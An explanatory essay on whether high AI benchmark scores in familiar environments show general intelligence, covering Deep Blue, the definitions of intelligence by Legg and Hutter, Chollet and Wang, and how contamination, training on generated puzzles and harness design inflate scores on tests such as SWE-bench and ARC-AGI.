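# Does strong performance in a known environment show general intelligence in AI systems?

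## What does it mean to perform well in a known environment?

Researchers in artificial intelligence have mostly measured progress by giving a system a task and scoring the result. The tasks range from board games and video games to exams and fixing software, and on many of them the best systems now do as well as skilled people or better. General intelligence has no agreed definition, but people who use the term usually mean an ability to handle many kinds of task, including tasks that neither the system nor its developers prepared for. Researchers have disagreed since the early days of computer chess about whether high scores on familiar tasks are good evidence of that ability.

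### Environments, tasks and benchmarks

The standard description of how an AI system acts comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from trial and feedback. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the decision maker the agent and everything it interacts with the environment. At each step the agent observes the environment's current state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, and the cycle repeats. For a chess program, the state is the position on the board, the actions are the legal moves, and the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end.

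In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues separate the environment from the task. An environment contains objects and the rules that govern them, while a task sets the criteria for which states are desirable and when an attempt has succeeded or failed. The same chessboard could therefore be used for two tasks, such as winning the game and losing it as fast as possible.

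A language model that repairs software works in the same loop. It reads some files, runs a command, reads the output and runs another command. In a survey of such environments for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain use a code repository as an example. The environment provides the operating system and the tools, the task is to fix a bug, and a grader checks whether the project's tests pass.

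A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress because they are cheap to run, easy to repeat and the same for everyone. Nobody can test a system on every input it might meet, so designers choose a sample that they hope is representative. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that people often treat the resulting score as evidence of broader capabilities. Inferring from 500 software repairs to software repair in general carries the usual risks of sampling, but inferring to general intelligence needs further argument.

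The score measures skill, which is how well a system does on a given task, regardless of how it came to do so. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the web guide to a set of puzzle benchmarks that grew out of Chollet's paper, names two things that contribute to skill. One is prior knowledge, which the system has before the test starts, from training or from its developers. The other is experience, which is the information it gathers about the task while learning it.

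### What a system or its developers can know in advance

An environment is known if the system or its developers encountered its rules, goal or typical problems before the test. Developers matter because someone who has studied a task can build the solution into the system. Chollet therefore distinguishes situations that are new to the system from situations that are new to both the system and its developer. "Known" covers very different amounts of preparation, as in a game of chess, a software repair and a leaked exam question.

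A chess program's developers know all the rules before the first move, and the whole board is visible. In a software repair, the rules of the programming language are familiar, but the system has to find out how the particular codebase behaves by reading and running it. Knowing all the rules can still leave nearly all the work to do. As *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out, a person may understand exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

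Even in a familiar environment with a clearly stated goal, the goal that the grader enforces may be partly hidden. In chess the goal is checkmate, and everyone agrees on what that is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a less clear case in software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and it succeeds only if its changes pass a set of tests that it never sees. In one problem the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the report, so a good repair that uses any other name fails.

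Developers may also know what kind of problem a system will face without knowing the exact problem. Most middle-game chess positions have never occurred before, but practice on old ones helps with new ones. Students can likewise prepare for an exam by practising on past papers. AI companies can prepare their systems very directly, since they use environments of this sort for training as well as testing. An employee of a firm that builds these environments told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

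Last, the exact problem may be known, as when an exam question leaks. OpenAI makes the same comparison for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's problems and fixes are public and can end up in training data, which researchers call contamination. Students who have seen the exam may not have memorised the answers, but they will do better than students who have not.

A score of 90% alone doesn't show how much the test-taker had to work out. Someone who knows only the rules of chess still has to work out almost everything else about the game, whereas an exam candidate who already has the question and its answer only has to remember the answer.

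### Why Deep Blue did not settle the matter

For a long time chess looked like an exception, a game so demanding that playing it well would be enough to show general intelligence. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. This was reasonable, since strong human players plan, search, learn from their defeats and study books, abilities that Newell still listed in 1973 as part of chess. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that programs able to beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", liable to get bored and ask to talk about poetry.

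In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by its builders, describes a machine with 480 purpose-built chess chips that examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. It compared positions with an evaluation function, a formula that scored each one on more than 8,000 features such as king safety and pawn structure. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version by 4 to 2 in 1996. The team spent most of the time before the rematch on that formula, and added some features in response to particular weaknesses that the 1996 games had exposed. The engineers, rather than the machine, therefore did much of the adjusting to Kasparov's play.

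After Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, the computer scientist Ernest Davis compared the machine with Hofstadter's prediction in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Davis noted that Deep Blue could not discuss poetry or answer the question "What is checkmate?" and could only "generate a next move of extraordinary quality". He credited Kasparov's victory to abstraction, the ability to step outside the game and see where the machine was weak. He allowed that a later machine might win anyway, but held that this would not change the value of abstraction.

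Experts agreed about what Deep Blue did but disagreed about whether to call it thinking or AI. In February 1996 a New York Times reporter interviewed several of them for an article that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Simon was willing to call it thinking because the program discarded useless lines of play as well as searching through the rest. The philosopher John Searle replied that chess is mathematically trivial, since the players have perfect information and every position has an optimal move, and that a better chess machine matters no more than a better pocket calculator. Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess, concluding that one can play it without deep thought, much as one can fly without flapping wings. IBM denied on its own website that the machine used AI at all. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, thought this absurd because AI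 researchers had developed the search methods at the machine's core.

McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, argued that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because its wings do not flap. McDermott also rejected the complaint that the machine searched "blindly", arguing that any real explanation of intelligence, including in brains, will break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent. But McDermott rated Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent because its abilities were so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

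McDermott's diagnosis seems right, and Chollet explains why so many able people had expected otherwise. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have acquired the skill through some general capacity to learn. Among people, then, the skill is good evidence of the capacity. The same inference fails for machines, because a machine can play strong chess without that capacity.

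### Three explanations of a high score

A high score in a known environment has at least three possible explanations. The system may be reproducing remembered answers. It may have a narrow skill that works on new examples of a familiar kind of problem but on little else. Or it may be reasoning adaptively, which means changing its strategy in response to evidence it finds during the task, and then succeeding.

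One small software repair can illustrate all of them. Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, once had a login function that queried the database even when no username had been supplied. The repair adds two lines that make the function stop early. A model could arrive at the same two lines in three ways. It could have seen them in training, and OpenAI did get one of its models to reproduce this repair from a short hint. It could have learned from many similar bugs to check for missing input. Or it could have traced the login through unfamiliar code, guessed at the cause, seen its first attempt fail and revised the guess.

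These explanations overlap. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores past situations with the right action for each, and treats any new situation as if it were the nearest stored one. The table does slightly more than recall, because it can handle situations it has not stored. With enough stored examples it could master any video game without getting any better at generalising. A system can also combine methods. In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue played its first seventeen moves from stored tables: nine from a hand-prepared opening book, which Korf called "a rote table of moves", and eight from statistics on grandmaster games. It then began to search, and its play for the rest of the game showed very strong but narrow skill.

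An evaluator can rarely tell from the final result which explanation is correct. Bieger and colleagues compare judging a tennis player by the match score with judging by careful study of the play, and note that the score is much easier to collect but leaves out a lot of information. To tell the explanations apart, an evaluator can study how the system reached its answer or choose a test on which the explanations predict different results.

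### How far a result should move an opinion

A result supports a claim only if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. This basic rule of probability applies to benchmarks too. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, likewise treats a benchmark score as data for inferring capability, and calls for evaluators to state their assumptions about capability explicitly.

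An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on those assumptions. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is general and an 80% chance that it is specialised. Out of 100 such systems, 20 would be general and 80 specialised. If 90% of general systems and 80% of specialised ones pass a familiar test, then 18 general and 64 specialised systems pass. Passing this test raises the probability that a system is general only from 20% to 22% (18 out of 82). If 80% of general systems but only 10% of specialised ones pass a different test, then 16 general and 8 specialised systems pass. Passing that test raises the probability from 20% to 67% (16 out of 24).

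The general rule is short if one works in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of general systems ÷ pass rate of specialised systems)

The starting odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Passing the familiar test multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, and passing the other test multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. Evaluators with different starting estimates will reach different final estimates, but they can agree on the multiplier, which does not depend on how hard the test feels or how impressive the performance looks. If the second test's questions leak and specialised systems start passing it 80% of the time, the multiplier drops to 1 and a pass leaves the estimate at 20%.

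The dispute over chess fits this pattern. Hofstadter's prediction amounts to the belief that specialised programs had a pass rate of about zero on the test of beating every human player. If so, a win would have been close to proof of general intelligence. When Deep Blue won, it was clearly specialised, so people raised their estimate of the pass rate. Nobody had good grounds for the old estimate, because nobody had yet built a specialised program that strong.

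Failing a familiar test can be stronger evidence than passing it. With the numbers above, 2 general systems and 16 specialised ones fail, so a failure lowers the estimate from 20% to 11%, while a pass raises it by only two points. This assumes that the scoring is sound. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro, about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct repairs, and others have tests that check too little, so incomplete repairs pass. Both kinds of error tend to bring the two pass rates closer together, which moves the multiplier towards 1.

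Weak evidence can accumulate. Ten passes on ten familiar tests, each with a multiplier of 1.125, would raise the estimate from 20% to about 45% if the tests were independent, meaning that a specialised system that passes one is no likelier to pass the next. Real benchmarks often overlap. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks with a common design, such as the same score format or task structure, sometimes correlated more strongly with each other than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Ten passes on tests of similar design may therefore reflect a single skill specific to that design, in which case multiplying by 1.125 ten times counts the same evidence more than once.

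## How do the main definitions separate intelligence from skill?

An evaluator has to decide which systems count as general before estimating how often general systems pass a test. Some definitions of intelligence are based on what a system can achieve across many environments, and others on how well it learns to do things it could not do before.

### Legg and Hutter: performance across all environments

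Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boiled some 70 published definitions down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Chollet points out that the sentence joins two ideas, skill (achieving goals) and generality (the wide range). Legg and Hutter then turned it into a formula, using the loop of actions, observations and rewards from reinforcement learning:

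Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The formula defines universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon). The agent, π, is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. The rule could be a program, a person pressing buttons or a series of coin flips.

Each μ is one environment, which gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

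K(μ), the complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed computer called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a trillion random coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the flips themselves. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count for far more than complex ones.

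There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally and still get a sensible total. They justify giving simpler environments more weight by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Since an intelligent agent should choose the simple pattern, the measure should weight environments so that this choice succeeds on average.

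Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue. It would earn a high reward in chess, but chess carries a small weight, and Deep Blue would earn little in other environments. They conclude that it has less universal intelligence than a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. This learner would play chess badly, but it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

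A toy version with three environments shows how the weights work. A specialist has mastered environment A but earns nothing in the other two, while a generalist does moderately well in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

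The generalist wins narrowly. The specialist would win if environment A carried more than 60% of the total weight, and here it carries 57%. If B and C had complexities of 3 and 4 instead of 2 and 3, their weights would fall to 0.125 and 0.0625. The generalist's total would then fall to about 0.41 while the specialist's stayed at 0.5, so the specialist would win even though neither system had changed.

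### Who chooses the weights?

Changing the reference machine can change the weight each environment gets in Legg and Hutter's measure. The weight depends on K, the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and that length depends on the programming language. Chess, for example, would be a one-line program in a language with a built-in command for it. Switching machines provably changes K by no more than a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. But the weights depend exponentially on K, so a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative scores of agents could shift for this reason, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as everyone used a simple reference machine.

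Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had designed, to work out how bad the effect could be. At each step, AIXI considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. It has the highest possible universal intelligence by construction, although no computer could run it.

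Leike and Hutter imagine an environment that gives an agent zero reward forever if its first move is the one AIXI would make, and the maximum reward forever if it makes any other. They give this environment almost all of the weight, say 0.999, and divide the rest among all the others. The rules allow this because every environment still has some weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while an agent that opens differently scores at least 0.999. By a related construction, they prove that any computable strategy, including doing nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score under some choice of machine.

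These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But ruling them out requires a criterion for naturalness, and they report that nobody has found a satisfactory one. Requiring a short translation to some agreed machine only moves the problem to the choice of that machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a partial remedy, making AIXI explore more so that it can learn to overcome a bad starting bias. This helps the agent, but its score still depends on the weights.

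*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as the reason for this formula's weights. Without that reason, the weights are only one of many possible choices.

Strong performance in one known environment still does not show general intelligence. A chess victory contributes one term to an infinite sum over environments, and that term would be decisive only if the weighting strongly favoured chess. Systems are difficult to compare when each does well in some environments and badly in others, as most real systems do.

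### Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skill

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a stated range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the final test differs from what it practised on. The definition controls for prior knowledge and experience because enough of either can produce skill without much intelligence.

A system in this sense is something that produces skill. A neural network together with its training procedure is a system, and the trained player that comes out at the end is a "skill program". Chollet holds that the skill program itself is no more intelligent than the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof. The formula is an average over all the tasks in the range, and each task contributes:

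value × skill × Σ probability of curriculum × [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The value is how much the evaluator cares about the task, and the skill is the level of performance that counts as solving it. A curriculum is one possible course of training, made up of situations, responses and feedback. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system to the required skill, so a system that reaches it half the time gets about half the credit.

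Chollet measures the other three quantities with the same idea of shortest programs that Legg and Hutter use. Take the shortest program that solves the task to the required standard, and suppose that it is 1,000 bits long:

- Priors are the share of those bits that the untrained system already supplies. If 400 further bits are enough to produce the solution from the untrained system, its priors are 0.6.
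- Experience is the relevant, new information that the system receives during training, as a share of the same 1,000 bits. Repetition costs nothing once the system has absorbed the lesson. If a fast learner needs ten steps and a slow learner a hundred, the formula charges the slow learner for all hundred.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. It is zero if behaviour that was good enough in training is also good enough in the test.

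In an invented example, two systems learn the same card game and reach the same standard every time. For the first, developers built in 60% of the solution, practice supplied 20%, and the remaining 20% was new in the test. For the second, developers built in 10%, practice supplied 30%, and 60% was new. If the task's value and the skill are both set to 1, each system's score is the new share divided by the sum of the other two. The first system gets 0.2 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25, and the second gets 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. Both would score the same on an ordinary benchmark, but the second is six times as intelligent on Chollet's measure.

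Chollet also sorts generalisation into levels:

- **None.** A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation faces no uncertainty, so it has nothing to generalise to.
- **Local generalisation, or robustness.** The system handles new examples of a familiar kind, as when a program trained on labelled photographs of cats and dogs sorts photographs it has not seen.
- **Broad generalisation, or flexibility.** The system handles a whole field of activity, including situations its designers did not foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee.
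- **Extreme generalisation.** The system handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has met. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples except living things, meaning humans and possibly some other species.

Most tests in known environments, such as fresh chess positions or unseen bug reports, measure only local generalisation. Chollet adds that combining many such tasks does not measure broader generalisation, because developers know the whole list and can prepare for each task. He therefore kept the test tasks hidden from developers when he went on to design the ARC puzzle series.

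### Does it matter what a system knew at the start?

A third card player starts with the complete strategy, supplied by its developers. Its priors are 1, and its experience and generalisation difficulty are both 0, so Chollet's formula gives it 0 ÷ 1 = 0. Legg and Hutter's measure would give it full marks for the game. It might even beat the other two, which lose hands while they learn.

If developers had somehow stored a good strategy for every environment, rather than for just one game, Legg and Hutter would place the system near the top of their scale, and Chollet would place it near the bottom. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. They write that they do not care whether an agent succeeds by a clever algorithm or by an absurdly large table of precomputed answers, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter confirm that the formula works this way, at least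 in a version where rewards count for less the further away they are. In that version, a table listing AIXI's actions for a long enough opening stretch can score arbitrarily close to AIXI itself. Such a table exists in principle, though nobody could compute its entries.

The formula takes some account of learning, because an agent that does not know which environment it is in collects more reward the sooner it finds out. Legg and Hutter even write that dealing with a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience and not of intelligence, which is close to Chollet's view. But their formula has no term for what the agent knew beforehand, so it cannot distinguish an agent that learns quickly from one that already had the relevant knowledge.

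Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but makes mistakes an adult would know to avoid. Someone hiring for a job that starts tomorrow wants the adult, and Chollet agrees that measuring skill is right when the task is the end goal. Someone who needs to know how a system will cope with a task nobody prepared it for should care more about its ability to learn.

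Chollet's discount for prior knowledge seems right for interpreting real tests. A real test covers a finite list of environments, and a system can do well on it because its developers gave it the knowledge those environments require. How the system earned its reward would matter much less if an evaluator could see its reward in all environments, but no evaluator can.

### Wang: adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

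*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". On this view, an intelligent system has incomplete information and limited time and computing power, and it has to use its past experience to do as well as it can. AIXI would not qualify, since it assumes unlimited computing power. An ordinary sorting program would not qualify either, because it never changes what it does.

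In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) calls a system's problem-solving ability at time t, S(t), its skill or expertise. Wang holds that the rate at which this ability changes, S′(t), is closer to what people mean by intelligence. A conventional program has a constant S(t), so its S′(t) is zero. The usual machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off, so its S′(t) falls towards zero. Wang wants to build systems that keep improving at a roughly steady rate.

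Suppose two systems both score 80 on a test today. One scored 80 when it was built and has not changed, while the other scored 20 a month ago. They are equally skilled but learn at different rates, which today's scores don't show. Like Chollet on chess, Wang holds that skill is a better guide to learning ability in humans, who start life with roughly similar abilities, than in computers, which have no common starting point.

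Wang's definition is close to Chollet's, as Wang notes, but the two treat resources differently. Chollet's formula counts information and leaves out computing time and energy, although Chollet says they could be added. Wang makes limited resources part of the definition itself. Legg and Hutter objected to definitions that include such limits, among them an early one of Wang's. They argued that if the limits are unavoidable, there is no need to mention them, and that if a new form of computing removed them, it would be odd to say that the enormously capable machines that resulted were not intelligent. They also argued that a rat that learned and solved problems as well as a human would not count as more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

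Wang's definition describes the conditions under which a system has to operate. It does not divide ability by resources, so the rat, though a good argument against doing that, does not count against it. The case of unlimited computing is harder for Wang and shows how far the definition departs from the everyday idea that a machine that solves every problem must be clever. In a reply to Wang, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) make a milder criticism along these lines and suggest that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role.

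Learning rate is also hard to measure once a system does well on a test. A score of 99 out of 100 leaves almost no room to improve, so S′(t) will be near zero however well the system learns. An evaluator needs a task that the system cannot yet do, and has to keep testing the system as it learns.

### Can anyone measure these quantities?

K cannot be computed. Proving that a program is the shortest that prints a given string requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can determine whether each of those will ever finish running. Finding a short program puts an upper limit on K, but in general one cannot prove that no shorter program exists.

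Legg and Hutter reply that a definition differs from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern of any kind, which no finite set of checks can confirm. Statisticians still test for randomness by looking for many particular patterns. Defining randomness as passing those tests would be worse, because someone could build a patterned sequence that passes them all. Defining intelligence as a high score on a fixed set of benchmarks carries the same risk.

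To make a workable test, Legg and Hutter suggest generating many random programs that describe environments, running the agent in each, and weighting its results by the length of the program. They would also replace K with a computable measure that counts running time as well as length. The existing C-Test does something similar with letter sequences. It gives a complexity of 9 to the sequence a, d, g, j (the answer is m) and higher values to sequences with subtler patterns, and people's results on it looked reasonable. However, it uses only fixed puzzles, and the test-taker never acts on anything. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to approximate the full measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and noted that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

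Chollet's formula also relies on shortest programs, so it has the same difficulty. It is also hard to apply to a large language model, which starts a test with whatever it learned from its training text. To calculate the model's priors for one software repair, an evaluator would need the shortest program that turns the model into the shortest solution, and nobody can find that program. Calling the training text "experience" instead of "priors" does not help much, because the formula adds the two and the evaluator has to measure both.

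Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical, and proposes to control it instead. He says evaluators should compare only systems with similar priors, state which priors a test assumes, and limit the practice material. He recommends assuming only what humans seem to have from birth, such as a basic sense of objects, of other agents and their goals, of small numbers, and of space. This works well for a purpose-built puzzle solver but is much harder to apply to a language model, which starts with far more prior knowledge that can't be removed for the test. Evaluators can still keep the tasks secret, which limits what the model knows about them but doesn't measure what it knows in general.

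Chollet's definition itself can also be questioned. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, contains the sensible objection that the broad everyday notion of intelligence probably does not reduce to efficiency in acquiring skills, although such efficiency is hard to deny as one sign of it. This does little to undermine Chollet's proposal, because he offered the definition as a useful guide for research, not as the one true meaning of the word.

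### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems raise a more basic problem for any claim of full generality. David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally.

For example, a predictor might see the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and have to guess the third. There are eight such strings. Whatever the first two digits are, the third is 0 in one string and 1 in another, so every rule for guessing, such as repeating the second digit or switching it, is right for exactly four of the eight. A predictor can do better than chance only if some strings are more likely than others and it assumes correctly which ones.

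Some critics have concluded from the no-free-lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, while their measure gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. This answers the critics, but it makes the ranking of agents depend on the weights. The theorem implies that no agent is better than another under equal weights, and Leike and Hutter's result implies that the choice of weights can put almost any agent on top. Legg and Hutter also allow that a more general theorem of this kind might limit every computable agent on their measure, although they knew of none.

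Chollet agrees that the theorem does not describe the actual world, where the laws of physics make some problems far more common than others, but still concludes from it that all learning depends on assumptions, and that people's assumptions suit some problems and not others. For example, people easily find a nearly shortest route through a small number of points on a flat surface, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is itself specialised, and that calling a system general makes sense only for a stated range of tasks. Chollet proposes using the tasks that matter to people as that range, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that would not depend on human concerns.

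## How can prior knowledge raise a score without new reasoning?

Chollet's definition discounts the prior knowledge that a system brings to a test. An AI system can get such knowledge in four main ways. Answers to the test may leak into its training data. Developers may train it on so many similar problems that few test problems are really new to it. It may have learned the conventions of the test's format. Or developers may write what they know into the harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Each of these helps specialised systems pass, so passing is weaker evidence that a system is general.

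### Leaked answers

Contamination can happen by accident. Someone posts a test question and its solution online, an AI company collects the page along with billions of others, and training adjusts the model to predict the page's text. If an evaluator later asks the question, the model can reproduce the solution, as one of OpenAI's models did with the Django repair.

Keeping the questions private helps, but testing a commercial model means sending them to the company that runs it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on a puzzle competition, describes two groups of 120 hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's 2025 puzzle set. One group has passed through companies' servers and carries some risk of leaking. ARC Prize reserves the other for scoring the final competition entries.

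Scores on public test questions become harder to trust as new models come out, because newer models may have seen the questions in training. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several models on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newer set of 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions. Two of the models were released after the games, which Fox and colleagues acknowledge may have helped them. They still consider the games useful for comparing harnesses. This seems right, because two harnesses that run the same model share whatever that model remembers, though a high score on its own is harder to interpret.

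### Training on a whole family of problems

A developer can also raise a score on private questions without seeing them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, explains how this could work for the older ARC puzzles. In those puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The developer asks a model to write more puzzles in this style and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats. This can produce millions of puzzles, so if the private puzzles resemble the public ones, many of them will be close to something the model has practised.

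How well this works depends on how many rules the family contains. Suppose, as an invented example, that every puzzle applies two operations in order, each chosen from a list of 100, such as rotating the grid or filling in a shape. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible rules, so a million generated puzzles would cover each rule about 100 times. A new hidden puzzle would then use a rule the model had already practised. If every puzzle applied four operations, there would be 100 million possible rules, and a million puzzles would cover at most 1% of them. A hidden puzzle would then usually require the model to combine operations in a way it had never practised.

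NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won the 2025 ARC competition, relied heavily on generated puzzles to train its small model, which solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The team also used test-time training, in which the model continues to train during the test on the few examples that come with each puzzle. The score therefore reflects both advance practice and some learning during the test, and it is not possible to tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

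ARC Prize tried to make the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones and from each other. It considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

### Recognising the format

Ordinary overfitting means a model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. Chollet and colleagues describe a newer kind, which depends on what the model knows about a field. Models that reason before answering can solve problems that differ somewhat from their training examples. If training has covered a field thoroughly and the hidden problems closely resemble the public ones, the hidden problems may all be similar enough to the training examples for the model to solve. In that case, the model will score well, but its score will overstate how well it would do on less familiar problems.

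Chollet and colleagues' evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model. The test software gives a model each ARC puzzle as a grid of integers, and the instructions mention neither ARC nor colours. People see the same puzzles with a different colour for each integer. While solving a puzzle, Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches ARC's colour code. The researchers conclude that the training data contained enough ARC material for the model to recognise the format from the grids alone.

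This seems right, because even a model that knew ARC's ten colours but not their order would match both numbers to their colours only about once in 90 guesses. But the public puzzles use the same colour code as the hidden ones, so knowing it doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule. Familiarity could still help, since a model that recognises an ARC puzzle can start by trying the kinds of rules ARC puzzles tend to have.

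Chollet and colleagues think this knowledge helped models, but say they cannot measure by how much. They also cannot tell whether AI companies trained on ARC material deliberately. An evaluator could estimate the benefit of recognising the format by replacing the integers with unfamiliar symbols and seeing how far scores fall.

They also conclude more broadly that AI reasoning depends on how well the training data covers a field, while human reasoning does not. They point out that AI reasoning's successes in 2025, including gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came in fields with plenty of training material and answers that a computer or a judge can check. This fits their claim about AI but is not evidence for their claim about human reasoning.

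### Knowledge in the harness

Developers can also supply knowledge from outside the model. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. A harness can supply knowledge to a language model through written advice, special tools or a fixed strategy.

Some of this knowledge is easy to spot because it is in the agents' instructions. Fox and colleagues also tested their agents on NetHack, a difficult dungeon game in which death ends the run. They instructed the agents to eat before reaching the hunger level called "Weak", to avoid digging near enemies, and to consider engraving the word "Elbereth" on the floor, which deters many attackers. A newcomer might die many times before learning all this. The agents received the same advice with and without the memory system being tested, so the advice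 does not explain the difference between them, but it may account for part of every score.

In the most extreme case, a harness contains the solution. ARC Prize released a harness that replays the moves of human players and scores 100% on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, to show that a perfect score on them need not involve any intelligence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also includes the organization's own entry, the "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3%. No other entry on the public games beat it until July 2026.

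ARC Prize also ran a test of whether harnesses carry over to games their designers have not seen. It hired researchers to build general harnesses for three public games, known by the codes ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not had access to. *ARC-AGI-3* gives two examples, both using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6:

| Game | Score without a harness | Score with a harness from Duke University |
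|---|---|---|
| tr87 (a variant) | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| bp35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ARC Prize concludes that a harness's performance on games its designers have seen does not carry over to games they have not. The two examples, tr87 and bp35, don't show this, because neither was among the three games the harness builders had worked with. Both should have been new to them, yet the harness carried over to one and failed on the other. The games also differ in difficulty. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 6 of 12 people solved tr87 and only 2 of 14 solved bp35.

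*ARC-AGI-3* also does not state how many runs each score is based on, which matters because results vary a lot from run to run. With a later harness from the Duke team, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% per run on the public games. Its score was 60.1% when Fox and colleagues counted only the best of five runs on each game.

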